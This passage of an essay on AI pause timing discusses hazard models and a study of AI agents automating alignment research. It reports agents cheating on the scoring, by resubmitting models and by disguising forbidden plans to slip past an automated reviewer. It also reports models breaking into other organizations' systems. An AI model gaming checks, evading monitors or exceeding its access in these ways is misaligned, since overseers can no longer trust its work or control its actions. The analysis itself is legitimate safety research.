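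If the chance of catastrophe starts at 10 percent, the same 12-month pause would cut it to about 4 percent at the central productivity, and to about 8 percent at a quarter of that productivity. Both reductions are larger than the 0.8 percentage points needed to justify a year's delay for people alive now, even if advanced AI ended all deaths as soon as it arrived. If the chance starts at 1 percent, the pause would cut it by only about 0.6 points even at the central productivity, which is too little to justify the delay by that standard.

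Gan also assumes that researchers never run out of easy discoveries, so the sixth halving takes no longer than the first. But Bostrom expects research on a finished AGI system to slow after a few months or a year. If each halving took 20 percent longer than the one before, the 5.8 halvings would take about 28 months instead of 17, leaving almost no time for anything else.

The most doubtful assumption is that knowledge carries over fully to stronger models. Gan's plan relies on it, because the company spends its whole first year studying the weakest model in the period. If half the knowledge lost its value by the end, the plan would need a productivity of 1.07, which is more than the central value.

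There is good reason to expect some loss. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, warned that methods for aligning AI may stop working just as AI starts to speed up its own development. Many of these methods work only if people can judge what a model does. A company that has learned to correct a model by checking the code it writes may have learned little about correcting one whose code nobody can follow.

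Other lessons should last longer. A locked-down network limits what a model can reach no matter how clever its code is, though a more capable model may be better at finding a way out. How much knowledge stays useful will probably vary between kinds of research, and a single figure such as "half" can't show that.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Amodei's claim that current models make safety research far more productive is plausible, since researchers can now study models that actually deceive people or break rules. But the claim is also a reason to doubt that their findings will stay useful. If research on the models of 2023 revealed little about the dangers of today's systems, research done now may be of little help with the systems of 2029.

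Current models might also raise productivity by doing the research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten kinds of misbehavior for which researchers already had tests:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- obeying harmful requests in disguise
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
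- lying under pressure
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- gaming a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- hiding uncertainty

For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and write up a proposed training method before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the model. The agents could see each other's scores and code. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

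Each method was scored by how much of the gap between a model's starting result and a perfect result it closed. Raising a model from 40 to 70 points out of 100, for example, closes half the gap. According to Anthropic, where part of the team works, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the misbehavior. For all ten misbehaviors, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

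Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a person.

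The comparison favors the agents, because they could test and revise their methods and the people couldn't. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. But easy trial and error is a real advantage of using agents, and they did just as well without a human idea to start from. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an earlier Anthropic project, also reduced several kinds of misbehavior with an automated agent.

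The test most relevant to the future was whether an AI model could improve a stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had been through little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

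That is impressive, but Sonnet was trying to improve its score on this audit, which covered only the ten known problems. Anthropic's full training has to address many others. The two models were also very close in ability, so the result is weak evidence about whether a method would still work after a large jump in capability.

### From test scores to hazards

None of these results measures safety productivity in Gan's sense. A method that closes 85 percent of the gap on tests of deception doesn't necessarily remove 85 percent of the hazard from deception, because the lies that could cause a catastrophe may differ from those in the tests.

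Problems without a test are harder still. To get from 57 times the cap down to the cap, a company has to remove more than 98 percent of the last model's hazard. If agents completely fixed every problem that has a test, the company would reach the cap only if the remaining problems made up less than about 1.8 percent of the original hazard. If they made up 10 percent, the hazard would still be nearly six times the cap.

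Existing tests miss serious problems. After its models broke into other organizations' systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise that no one can complete within the rules. These tests will help with the next model that behaves the same way, but Anthropic learned of the problem from the break-ins.

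Chen and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They didn't check whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks. Some dangerous behavior may also appear only when an agent works for days, in which case a single experiment could take days too. Agents would then lose much of the advantage they get from trying hundreds of half-hour methods.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But Anthropic relied partly on the agents' written reasoning to catch it, and thinks future models may reveal less in their reasoning. A company that hands its safety research to AI would then have to check both the new model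 and the AI that worked on making it safe.

Even if AI makes safety research much faster, safety may fall behind capabilities. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they help build their own successors. Capability research may gain more, since its progress is easier to measure.

If AI triples the speed of capability research and doubles the speed of safety research, then in six months a company makes what used to be 18 months of capability progress but only 12 months of safety progress. It does more safety research per month than before, but less for each step in capability. Each month of delay also allows twice as much safety research as it used to, so faster safety research can strengthen the case for slowing capability down.

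### Early months and late ones

The AI Futures Project thinks a month near the end of the 18-month period is worth more than one near the beginning, because the danger is greater by then and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and government. The group sees a weakness in limiting capability research to a constant share of computing power, because most of the extra time comes while systems are still fairly weak.

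Gan's main scenario favors early months. A pause lowers the summed hazard if it removes more later hazard than waiting adds. The table, calculated from his formulas, shows how much of the later hazard one month of research must remove to make a pause worthwhile.

| Month when the pause begins | Hazard of waiting a month | Hazard still ahead | Share research must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 1.39 | 0.2% |
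| 12 | 0.018 | 1.23 | 1.4% |
| 15 | 0.051 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 17 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 24% |

The central estimate of research productivity is 8.3 percent a month. At the start of the period, a pause is worthwhile even if research is only about a fiftieth as productive as that. By month 17, the current model is already dangerous and much of the hazard has passed, so research would have to be almost three times as productive as the central estimate for a pause to be worthwhile.

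However, month 0 is when AI fully automates software engineering, so Gan's result doesn't show that pausing now would be better than pausing then.

Safety research done later is worth more if stronger models make research more productive. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the company moves computing power from capability research to safety research. If productivity triples over the period, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of early knowledge is lost instead, the best time is month 2, but waiting until then helps negligibly. Waiting helps noticeably only if both happen. The best time is then month 9, with a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

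The gain from waiting is small, and waiting too long could be very harmful. In the main scenario, capability rises slowly for a year and then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months. Three quarters of the danger also falls in those three months. After about month 16.7, even a pause that moves all the computing power it frees to safety work raises the risk. A company that planned to stop in month 9 would have to recognize that it had reached that point before anything dramatic had happened.

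The model may still undervalue late research, because it leaves out any danger after month 18. Some people expect the danger to peak when AI is moderately smarter than humans, and to fall once people and AI systems understand how to build safe minds. If so, much of the danger would come after Gan's scenario ends, and knowledge gained in the scenario's last months would protect people when the danger is greatest. This gives a government a reason to save some of its available delay for later.

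Some safety work, such as training new researchers or developing a theory of why models form the aims they do, takes years, so it can't be put off until the best month to pause. The AI Futures Project worries that even a well-run cap on monthly risk would give companies little reason to pay for this work, since the work wouldn't lower the current month's risk.
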